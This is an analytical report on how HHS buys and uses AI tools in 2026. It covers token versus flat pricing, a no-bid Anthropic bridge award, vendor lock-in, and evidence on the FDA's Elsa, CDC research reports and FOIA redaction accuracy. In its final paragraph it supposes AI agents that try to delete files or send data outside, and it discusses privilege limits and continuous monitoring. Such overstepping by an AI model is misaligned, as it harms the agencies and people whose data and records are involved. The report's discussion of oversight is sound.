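In this example of how the change affects a budget, all the figures are invented except the 40 percent discount. HHS gives advanced AI to 1,000 employees. A hundred of them run agents and use 50 million tokens a month each, enough for about four jobs like the grants analyst's comparison of 200 reports. The other 900 mostly ask short questions and use half a million tokens a month each.

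The vendor offers two pricing options: $30 per user per month, or $3 per million tokens, discounted from a list price of $5. At the discounted rate, a heavy user costs $150 a month and a light user $1.50. The hundred heavy users account for 92 percent of the bill.

| One month's use | Tokens | Flat fee | Token charges |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 100 heavy users, 900 light users | 5.45 billion | $30,000 | $16,350 |
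| 200 heavy users, 800 light users | 10.4 billion | $30,000 | $31,200 |
| 100 heavy users running three times as many jobs | 15.45 billion | $30,000 | $46,350 |

In the first month, HHS pays much less if it is billed by the token. It loses that advantage if another hundred employees learn to use agents, which the department hopes, in its AI strategy, will happen as power users teach their colleagues. In the last case, the same hundred people have found more work for their agents, and the bill has nearly tripled.

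Federal agencies cannot legally spend more than Congress has provided, so HHS could not run up charges and find the money later. It would have to set aside a fixed amount, track the balance and limit use when the money ran low. If the budget were $20,000 a month, the 200 heavy users in the second case would exhaust it around the 19th, and the light users would lose access too unless an administrator had set separate limits.

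A percentage discount also gives HHS limited protection against price increases, because it applies to whatever the vendor charges, and new models often have different prices from old ones. If the hundred heavy users switched to a model with a list price of $10 per million tokens, HHS would pay $6 after the discount. The same amount of use as in the first month would then cost $31,350, more than the flat fee.

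Data from a pilot would help HHS most in choosing between these two kinds of contract. With the figures above, a flat fee costs HHS less only if more than about 19 percent of users are heavy. Across 75,000 employees, the flat fee would cost $27 million a year. Token charges would come to about $14.7 million if 10 percent of employees were heavy users and $4 million if 2 percent were. Without usage records, HHS would have to guess its share of heavy users, while the vendor could draw on its experience with thousands of other customers.

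The pilot's users would all be power users, so it could show how much power users consume but not how many of them the department has. Usage records from the chatbots that all staff already have would be a better guide to the number, if the vendors keep them by user and HHS asks for them.

By October, two of the department's main suppliers had stopped offering flat prices through OneGov. This made the usage data HHS had hoped to get from the pilot more valuable, but even a pilot that began the week after the deadline would have produced only about three months of data by then.

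### The planned award to Anthropic

On Monday, October 19, twelve days before Anthropic's old deal ended, HHS posted a notice that it intended to award the company a contract without competition. The notice's number begins with the same code as the June request's, so it came from the same buying office. HHS described the contract as a "limited continuity of services award" that would last while the department prepared a competition. Bruce (2026) reported in *HHS plans no-bid enterprise AI deal with Anthropic* that the purpose was to keep Claude running for employees after the $1 deal expired.

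According to Alder, HHS justified skipping a competition by first saying it needed chat, drafting, summarization, data-analysis workflows, application access and administrative controls. It then argued that only Claude could meet these needs, because Claude belongs to Anthropic and "the requirement is continuity of the existing Claude deployment".

This reasoning is close to circular. If HHS needs Claude to continue, only Claude can meet that need, but the same argument would justify renewing any product an agency already owns. Several companies sell tools that can draft, summarize and analyze data, if that is what HHS needs. The department implied in March that other tools would do, when it told Claude's users to switch to its "other approved enterprise AI solutions", as Fierce Biotech reported.

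Even if HHS needed Claude specifically, that would not fully justify a contract with Anthropic alone. Amazon and Google also sell access to the model through their cloud services, so HHS could have asked several sellers for prices on the same product. Staff might have lost their saved chats or familiar interface by switching sellers. That would be a fair objection, but it is narrower than the claim that no other seller could meet the need.

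Jessica Tillipman, the procurement law scholar who had praised parts of GSA's AI clause, told Alder that the notice looked like an admission that HHS depends on Claude. She found the services it described fairly general and called the claim that only one company could provide them a questionable use of sole-sourcing. In her view, if switching was too expensive or too much trouble, HHS had negotiated badly despite many warnings, including some she had published. Neither HHS nor Anthropic answered Alder's questions.

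The criticism that HHS failed to plan ahead is hard to dispute. HHS had known since 2025 that the cheap offers were temporary, and by June 2026 it was asking vendors about a larger purchase. Under federal law, agencies cannot use a lack of advance planning to justify avoiding competition. It is less clear that HHS negotiated badly, because GSA had negotiated the $1 deal, and an agency has little bargaining power over the renewal terms of something it gets for a dollar.

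### The case for an interim contract

HHS had a better argument for the award than the one it gave. The department knew from March how much disruption the sudden loss of Claude can cause, and a competition among several vendors could not have finished in the twelve days that remained. A contract of a few months would let staff keep working until HHS could compare Claude with its rivals properly. If HHS then chose a rival, staff could move their files on a schedule.

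HHS also had some excuse for being late. Until Judge Lin's ruling on August 27, it could keep using Claude only because of a temporary court order, so negotiating a long contract with Anthropic over the summer might have been wasted work. As of October 19, GSA had not announced what would follow the $1 deal, so HHS could not count on a replacement. The buying office also had other work, and HHS's procurement plan describes the office as a service the department was still establishing and expanding.

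The new OneGov terms, which came eight days after the notice, weakened this argument. HHS could now buy Claude by the token with no minimum commitment, so it had less need for a separate deal to avoid a gap. But it still had to place and fund an order, and agencies generally have to justify choosing a particular product even when they buy it through a GSA contract.

A short contract seems reasonable, but not for the reason HHS gave. HHS could have written that it had run out of time, that a second sudden cut-off would waste public money, and that the contract would end on a certain date. That would have been embarrassing and perhaps harder to defend legally, but competitors would have known when to expect a chance to bid. Contractors call this kind of award a bridge contract. A common problem with bridge contracts is that agencies extend them when the competition for the next contract runs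 late.

No public notice gives the contract's value or shows that HHS signed it. The four-week delay in the Bryce case matters more here than it did for the pilot, because an award at the end of October would have been only five weeks old in early December. It is also unclear which existing agreements the contract would continue, and Alder could not tell from the notice.

### How one supplier becomes hard to leave

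Tillipman's complaint is about vendor lock-in, which the department had promised to avoid in its own AI strategy. Leaving Claude would be hard because employees have built work around it. The published terms don't require HHS to stay, and the new discount has no minimum purchase, so the department could leave immediately without paying a penalty.

Suppose, again with invented figures, that 5,000 employees use Claude regularly and each would need four hours to move files, rewrite saved prompts and check that a rival product's answers are good enough. At $60 an hour, switching would cost $1.2 million in staff time. If the rival were $300,000 a year cheaper, HHS would need four years to recover that cost, and the products will have changed several times by then. Anthropic could therefore charge somewhat more than its competitors and still keep the business. The estimate excludes any systems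 that divisions have connected to Claude, which may take engineers weeks to move.

HHS could reduce the four hours. If employees keep their prompts and finished work in the department's own folders, they have less to move. If a department's software can send the same request to more than one model, as at the State Department, much of the change is invisible to users. HHS could also test a new model once, on a few dozen standard tasks with known answers, instead of leaving 5,000 people to test it separately. None of this requires a large contract, and HHS could do most of it during an interim award.

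Dependence on Anthropic also carries a risk unrelated to price. Courts have split over the company's dispute with the Pentagon. *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'* (Kelley, 2026) reported Lin's finding that the company's products posed no meaningful threat to national security. But the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., backed the Defense Department's removal of Anthropic from its supply chain under a different law, which the court read broadly, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech*. That decision concerned the Pentagon's supply chain, and the October notice shows that HHS was still willing to buy from the company. Still, HHS has already lost Claude once because of the Pentagon dispute, so it has reason to keep a second tool in working order.

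### The larger competition

In the October notice, HHS called the competition it was preparing the "HHS Enterprise Frontier SI Models and Advanced Features multiple-award BPA". The name is close to the pilot's, and the plan matches what HHS outlined in June. Alder reported on October 20 that it was unclear whether the competition had begun. No solicitation under that name has become public since.

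If the CDC wanted a coding agent for 300 people under such an agreement, for instance, it could describe the work, ask the vendors in the group for prices and pick one without starting a new procurement. It could pick a different vendor the following year. HHS can therefore switch vendors legally, and a vendor that expects a rival to bid on the next order has some reason to keep its price down. But if the CDC's staff would need months to change tools, the incumbent will win most of the later orders.

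If HHS waits for the pilot's results, the "limited" award to Anthropic would have to cover most of a year, or HHS would have to renew it. Even if HHS signed pilot contracts at the end of September, the first six months would end in March 2027, and awarding a BPA before that summer would be quick. If HHS instead opened the competition this winter, it could end the interim award sooner, but it would be choosing vendors without the evidence the pilot was meant to provide.

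A sensible compromise might be for HHS to set up the agreement early with several vendors, promise none of them a minimum amount of business, and use the pilot's results to decide on the first large orders. It would still need to settle some terms beforehand, including how vendors count use. HHS had hoped to develop the AI Consumption Unit for that purpose.

The letters "SI" in the name almost certainly stand for "Super Intelligence". HHS expands them that way in its pilot of AI for public records requests, which Robles (2026) reported on November 30 in *HHS tests AI in FOIA processing, launches ‘radical transparency’ website*. In federal contracting, "SI" more often means a systems integrator, a company that assembles other firms' products, but "frontier systems integrator models" would make little sense. HHS has not publicly explained where the label came from or why it replaced "AI", the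 term used in the June documents.

Bidders should not read much into the notice's use of "superintelligence". Researchers usually reserve the word for a system that far exceeds people at nearly everything, but the needs HHS listed were chat, drafting, summaries and data analysis.

### Which contracts HHS can still use

In June, Smith (2026) reported in *HHS to Sunset All NITAAC GWACs in October* that HHS would also lose its own governmentwide technology contracts. NITAAC, the NIH center behind CIO-SP3, would close them all on October 29, and HHS would move this buying to GSA.

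Orders that agencies placed before CIO-SP3 closed can continue, but NITAAC told buyers that orders placed on or after June 8 had to end by December 31, 2028, including option periods. If HHS bought the pilot through CIO-SP3 during the summer, the closure would not interrupt it, since the pilot was to last a year at most. But HHS could not place a new order through CIO-SP3 for the department-wide tools that might follow.

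GSA's Multiple Award Schedule is the obvious replacement. GSA has added Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT to it, and agencies can set up blanket purchase agreements under schedule contracts, so HHS could use one for its planned agreement. This would save time because GSA has already checked the vendors and negotiated ceiling prices. Companies without a schedule contract would have to get one or work through a firm that has one, which could keep some smaller AI companies out.

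HHS would also depend more on decisions at GSA. GSA dropped Anthropic from its main catalog on the day of President Trump's order in February and announced Claude's return to the schedule only on April 3, according to Wiley Connect. An agreement with five vendors would protect HHS if one of them raised its prices or fell behind, but it would protect HHS much less against another order like February's if all five held their contracts through GSA.

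## What AI use inside the department has shown so far

Parts of HHS already use AI for the kinds of work the pilot would study. CMS and the FDA have published figures on how many employees use it, the CDC has graded reports written by an AI research tool, and the department has timed a system that removes confidential details from public records. In nearly every case, the figures come from the office that runs the tool, and most measure use or speed.

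### How many employees use AI

For months, CMS has said that about 80 percent of its workforce uses AI, including the agency's own chatbot, CMS Chat. But according to FedScoop's *Top CMS tech official says agency is shifting focus from AI usage* (2026), its chief information officer, Patrick Newbold, questioned in September whether that number matters, because it doesn't show whether the technology improves anything for the people CMS serves.

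The figure also doesn't show how often employees use AI or what they use it for. Someone who asks CMS Chat one question a month and a programmer who works with it all day could both count. HHS could treat 80 percent only as an upper limit on the share of power users at CMS. It would need the actual share to tell whether a flat fee or token charges would cost less.

Newbold wants CMS to start from the result it is trying to achieve and treat AI as one possible way to get there. CMS tracks such results in a forum called Tech Pulse, which it set up about twenty months earlier and modeled on one at the Social Security Administration. Newbold gave the example of a goal to run CMS systems on several companies' clouds by the end of the fiscal year.

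That example doesn't fit the argument very well. CMS would know whether it had met the goal, but Medicare patients probably wouldn't notice, and AI may have had little to do with the result. A better test would compare how long offices with and without AI take to decide appeals over denied claims, and how often later reviewers overturn their decisions. Newbold still considers usage worth tracking, saying CMS has to understand and control it to keep costs down because model makers have revealed little about long-term prices.

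The FDA's figures also measure only how many people use AI. In December 2025, the FDA announced that more than 70 percent of its staff voluntarily used Elsa, its AI assistant, according to internal data. According to Sidley's *FDA's Elsa at Eleven Months*, Kennedy testified in April 2026 that more than 90 percent of FDA reviewers were using AI to speed up drug approvals. The two figures cover different groups, so they don't show that use grew by 20 points. They also don't show that approvals are faster. To show that, the FDA would have to compare review times for similar applications and check that the quicker reviews had not missed anything.

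### Agents and errors

The optional agentic tools that the FDA offered all its employees in December 2025 resemble what HHS wanted to try in the pilot. The FDA suggested that staff use them to manage meetings, review products before they go on sale, monitor safety afterward, and help with inspections and administrative work. An FDA spokesperson called the tool "exploratory" and said the agents do not make regulatory decisions, according to Tobacco Reporter's *FDA Deploys Agentic AI to Assist Regulatory Reviews*.

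The agency also invited staff to spend two months building agents and to demonstrate them in January 2026. The demonstrations could have shown HHS which tasks suit an agent, but the FDA gave no results from them when it announced its next version of Elsa in May.

The public evidence about Elsa's mistakes is anecdotal. In July 2025, the month after the launch, CNN quoted six current and former FDA officials on problems with the assistant, according to Pharmaceutical Executive (2025). Three employees said Elsa had cited nonexistent studies or misrepresented real ones, according to Engadget's *FDA employees say the agency's Elsa generative AI hallucinates entire studies*. "Anything that you don't ..." one of CNN's sources said. Elsa also could not access many of the documents reviewers need to judge a product, according to NBC Palm Springs (2025), which carried CNN's report.

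FDA officials had earlier described Elsa more confidently, according to RAPS's *FDA says Elsa can't hallucinate*. But when the complaints became public, Jeremy Walsh, then the agency's chief AI officer, acknowledged the problem and said Elsa was no different from many other language models, according to The Decoder's *FDA is using an AI system*.

These accounts don't show how often Elsa makes errors. Six people may not be typical of thousands of users, and a reviewer who finds one invented study will remember it better than many accurate summaries. The accounts also describe Elsa's first version. The FDA has since changed the model behind it, so the 2025 complaints are poor evidence of how accurate Elsa is now.

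The FDA launched Elsa 4.0 in May 2026, with custom agents, chart-making and better search. It also began connecting Elsa to HALO, a new platform that combines more than 40 of the agency's data sources. Staff would then not have to upload documents by hand, which should help with the missing documents. The FDA said its experts verify all of Elsa's inputs and analysis, as well as how staff use the output, but it published no accuracy figures.

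Athni (2026), in *US Food and Drug Administration Shifts to AI-Enhanced Regulatory Review With Elsa*, warned that errors can spread further through a connected system. Suppose a reviewer asks Elsa for every injury report about a heart device, and the search misses those filed under the device's old name. A reviewer who collected the files personally might notice the gap. With Elsa, the incomplete count could go straight into a chart and then into a colleague's safety assessment.

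The FDA is also using AI to help choose facilities for one-day inspections, which it began in April 2026 at sites it considers low-risk. It had completed more than 40 by May, and most ended with no need for further action, according to Sidley. But low-risk sites should usually pass however they are chosen. To learn whether the AI chooses well, the FDA would have to give a random sample of these facilities a full inspection and see what the short visits miss.

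AI may be less useful once an inspector arrives. *FDA officials discuss new AI tool HALO, other applications of AI* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that Steven Musser, the FDA's associate commissioner for human foods, said inspectors would find it difficult to take in the information during a visit. Musser thought AI was better suited to spotting unusual patterns in imports. HHS hoped to collect similar judgments from its power users about which parts of a job a tool fits.

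The CDC came closer to measuring quality in an internal study of Deep Research, an OpenAI tool that works through many sources and writes a report. According to FedScoop's *HHS’s reported AI uses soar, including pilots to address staff ‘shortage’*, 94 percent of prompts led to "successful, high-quality reports", most of them within 30 minutes. This is encouraging for long research tasks, but FedScoop's account does not include the number of prompts, who graded the reports or what counted as success. If employees graded their own reports after a quick read, they could easily have missed an invented source. It also matters how the other 6 percent failed, because a plausible but false report could mislead a health department, while an unfinished one would waste half an hour.

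### Public records requests

Under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), anyone can request an agency's records, and the agency must release them after removing exempt material such as personal details and trade secrets. HHS is testing a system that searches for records, identifies duplicates and proposes redactions, the passages to black out, with a reason for each. The results are in HHS's *SI FOIA Pilot Overview*. (Federal agencies now write "SI" instead of "AI" because of an executive order, according to the FDA (2026).)

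In one test, the system processed 13,089 pages in 8 hours and 4 minutes, or about 1,623 pages an hour. In another, it processed 44,811 pages in 19 hours and 16 minutes, or about 2,326 an hour. The second rate is 43 percent higher, but the documents in that test were shorter, averaging three pages instead of twelve, and may have been easier.

Review speed varied even more for spreadsheets. The system reviewed one with 17,457 cells in about two and a half minutes. Another, with 231,457 cells, took "a few days", although it would have taken about 33 minutes at the same speed. Some cells contained a single piece of data and others more than 1,100 words, which may explain the difference. HHS would badly underestimate the time it needs if it planned around the fastest example.

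All these times are for the software alone. HHS says analysts review and approve every suggestion, and in the first test the system made 148,813 redactions, about 11 per page. At three seconds each, approving them would take one analyst 124 hours, or about three working weeks. That may still be much faster than redacting the pages by hand, but HHS did not publish how long its analysts spent on the review, and it did not time people doing the same job without AI. It estimated only that the job would have taken people "voluminous reviewer-days".

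HHS also reports an error rate below 5 percent for records submitted for its review, but does not say what it counted as one error. The rate depends heavily on that definition, as the totals from the first test show.

| Unit counted | Total in the test | 5 percent of the total |
|---|---:|---:|
| Documents | 1,102 | 55 |
| Pages | 13,089 | 654 |
| Redactions | 148,813 | 7,441 |

If HHS counted redactions, the rate might not include missed names, because a name the system overlooks leaves no redaction to count. If it counted documents, a document with forty mistakes might count as one error, the same as a document with one mistake.

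It is also unclear how the rate combines missed and excessive redactions. A missed redaction can expose a patient's name, which HHS cannot take back after release. An excessive one hides information the public has a right to see, and the requester may never know. HHS reports that analysts found no missed names, personal addresses or identifying numbers in the pages they checked, but a system that blacked out every line would get the same result, and HHS gives no comparable result for excessive redactions. In September, *The US government plans to use AI to help redact documents* (Dent, 2026) raised the possibility that AI would lead agencies to withhold more. Eleven redactions per page might be right for personnel files but far too many for a policy memo, and HHS does not describe the records.

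HHS also doesn't say how many pages analysts checked, so readers can't tell how strong the finding of no missed names is. When a random sample contains no errors, statisticians commonly estimate the highest plausible error rate by dividing three by the sample size. If analysts checked 300 pages, up to 1 percent of the 13,089 pages, or about 130, could still have a missed name. If they checked 3,000, the limit would be 0.1 percent, or about 13 pages.

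HHS's two statements about human review are compatible only if approving the system's suggestions is different from checking the pages. An analyst can reject unnecessary redactions by going through the list of proposed ones, but to find a name the system missed, someone has to read the text that remains visible.

The FDA's figure for its own requests is even harder to interpret. An official said in May that AI tools let the agency handle them 85 percent more efficiently than manual work, Eglovitch reported. This could mean that staff need 85 percent less time per request, or that they finish 85 percent more requests in the same time. A request that used to take ten hours would now take an hour and a half under the first reading and about five and a half hours under the second. With 12,000 requests a year, the difference would be about 47,000 hours.

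HHS could settle most of these questions with records that experienced analysts have already redacted. It could run unredacted copies through the system and count the missed and excessive redactions separately. HHS says CMS has been building its own redaction tool, and testing both tools on the same files would allow a fair comparison.

### What the inventory counts

HHS publishes an inventory of its AI uses each year. The 2024 inventory listed 271, according to Government Executive's *HHS’ 2024 AI use case inventory shows move toward internal chatbots* (2025). FedScoop reported that the number rose by 65 percent in 2025, to roughly 447, and that over half of the entries were still in a pilot or at an earlier stage.

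The Bipartisan Policy Center, a Washington research group, sorted the entries of four divisions by stage. Fierce Healthcare's *AI use is surging across HHS, jumping 148% at the FDA* presents the center's figures as percentages, but they are almost certainly counts, because NIH's figures add up to 124, its total number of AI uses.

| Division | Before deployment | Pilot | Deployed | Retired | Total |
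|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| NIH | 35 | 21 | 48 | 20 | 124 |
| CDC | 29 | 31 | 35 | 8 | 103 |
| CMS | 40 | 14 | 16 | 3 | 73 |
| FDA | 13 | 12 | 42 | 0 | 67 |

NIH's total rose 51 percent from 82 the year before. It includes 20 uses that NIH had retired, which leaves 104 in operation or development. The reasons for retiring those 20 would help HHS plan a larger purchase, because they might show which tools staff stopped using and which cost too much to connect.

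CMS had only 16 AI uses in regular operation, although 80 percent of its staff use AI. A chatbot for thousands of people can count as one entry, and so can a small program that sorts mail for one office. A 65 percent rise in entries therefore does not mean that employees do 65 percent more of their work with AI.

The Bipartisan Policy Center warned that new reporting requirements could also account for part of the rise. HHS left out the code numbers that would let readers match this year's entries with last year's, so outsiders can't easily tell new tools from renamed ones.

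The inventory is weakest on safeguards. Cody Venzke of the American Civil Liberties Union pointed out that just one entry showed where to find a privacy impact assessment and that many fields were blank, according to FedScoop. HHS also listed few high-impact uses, which puzzled some researchers. It may have few of them, or its divisions may not have recognized the ones they have. HHS would need to know which is true before giving agents to thousands of employees, who will find their own uses for them.

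### Support for staff, or a substitute

While the inventory grew, HHS lost about 18,000 civilian employees between December 2024 and January 2026. The FDA lost about 3,500 to terminations in April 2025, though HHS began rehiring some of them in May, according to Athni. The CDC cut 30 percent of its workforce, ABC News reported. NIH had about 17,000 employees in early 2026, more than 4,000 fewer than about a year earlier, according to Federal News Network's *NIH expands AI pilots amid staffing reductions* (2026).

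HHS has since tried to rebuild its workforce while making some remaining jobs less secure. In May 2026, a month after Kennedy announced the plan to hire 12,000 people and "rightsize" the department, HHS laid off employees and reclassified jobs, according to Nextgov/FCW. Even if HHS hired all 12,000 and nobody else left, it would have about 86,800 employees, about 6,200 fewer than in December 2024.

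Hiring has been slow in places. The FDA still had more than 1,000 open jobs in November, according to *The FDA has over 1k open jobs* (Bilodeau, 2026). CDC leaders told staff in October that they had nearly finished a hiring plan, but employees had heard similar messages since March, according to *CDC hiring plan and more permanent leadership coming soon, director tells staff* (Heckman, 2026).

These trends could mean that AI supports the employees who remain. Nick Weber, who was acting head of NIH's scientific computing services, called AI a "boon" for an agency trying to maintain its services with "a diminished staff". Many NIH employees also seem to want it. According to Federal News Network, about 2,000 people had joined an NIH group that meets twice a month to share how they use generative AI. The FDA's tools are optional, and a reviewer with too many files may welcome help with summaries.

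The other reading is that the department is using AI to make up for lost staff. In the inventory, its Office for Civil Rights listed "staffing shortages" as the problem it wanted to solve with two tools. One was ChatGPT, for explaining legal concepts and finding patterns in court rulings. HHS also fired workers in its records-request offices before developing the redaction system, according to California Insider's *RFK Jr. Vows Transparency After Firings of Freedom of Information Act Workers*. Valerie Wirtschafter, who studies AI at the Brookings Institution, told FedScoop that the department might have caused the shortages itself.

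Both readings can be true, even of the same office. The order of events suggests that HHS cut jobs first and then looked to AI to fill some of the gaps, rather than cutting jobs because AI had already taken over the work. The FDA's mass terminations came two months before Elsa's launch and five months before HHS gave ChatGPT to all staff, and most of the uses in the inventory were still not in regular operation at the end of the year. To show how far AI has filled the gaps, HHS would have to publish each office's staff numbers, workload and backlog before and after it adopted a tool.

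Under either reading, fewer employees have to check more AI-generated work. Suppose ten reviewers each spend two hours a day checking reports, and the office produces 20 reports a day. Each report gets an hour of checking. If two reviewers leave and AI helps the office produce 40 reports a day, the remaining eight, still working two hours each, have only 24 minutes per report. The office looks twice as productive, but its checks are much less thorough. That is a serious problem if, as CNN's source said of Elsa, staff can't rely on anything they don't have time to double-check.

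Catching AI errors takes experience as well as time. A reviewer with twenty years in cardiology may notice that a cited trial doesn't exist, while a new employee may have to look it up, or may not think to. The 12,000 new hires would help eventually, but experienced staff would have to train them first. Athni also warned that reviewers who rely on AI for analysis may gradually lose the skill to spot its errors.

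The FDA had also lost its commissioner, chief AI officer and acting chief information officer by July 2026, according to *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?* (Bilodeau, 2026). Tala Fakhouri, a former AI policy official at the agency, said it was unclear who now governed its AI work.

Job insecurity could affect review less visibly, because employees who have become easier to dismiss may hesitate to hold up work or to report that a tool their managers favor is failing. No published evidence shows this has happened at HHS, but RAPS's *This Week at FDA* reported that some staff feared in the autumn that a new performance assessment would lead to more layoffs.

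Will reported that the Agriculture Department official who, after cuts, called human review "untenable" proposed instead giving agents minimal privileges and monitoring them continuously. HHS could do both with relatively few people, and these measures would limit the damage from an agent that tried to delete files or send data outside. They would not help a drug reviewer decide whether the agent had summarized a trial correctly.
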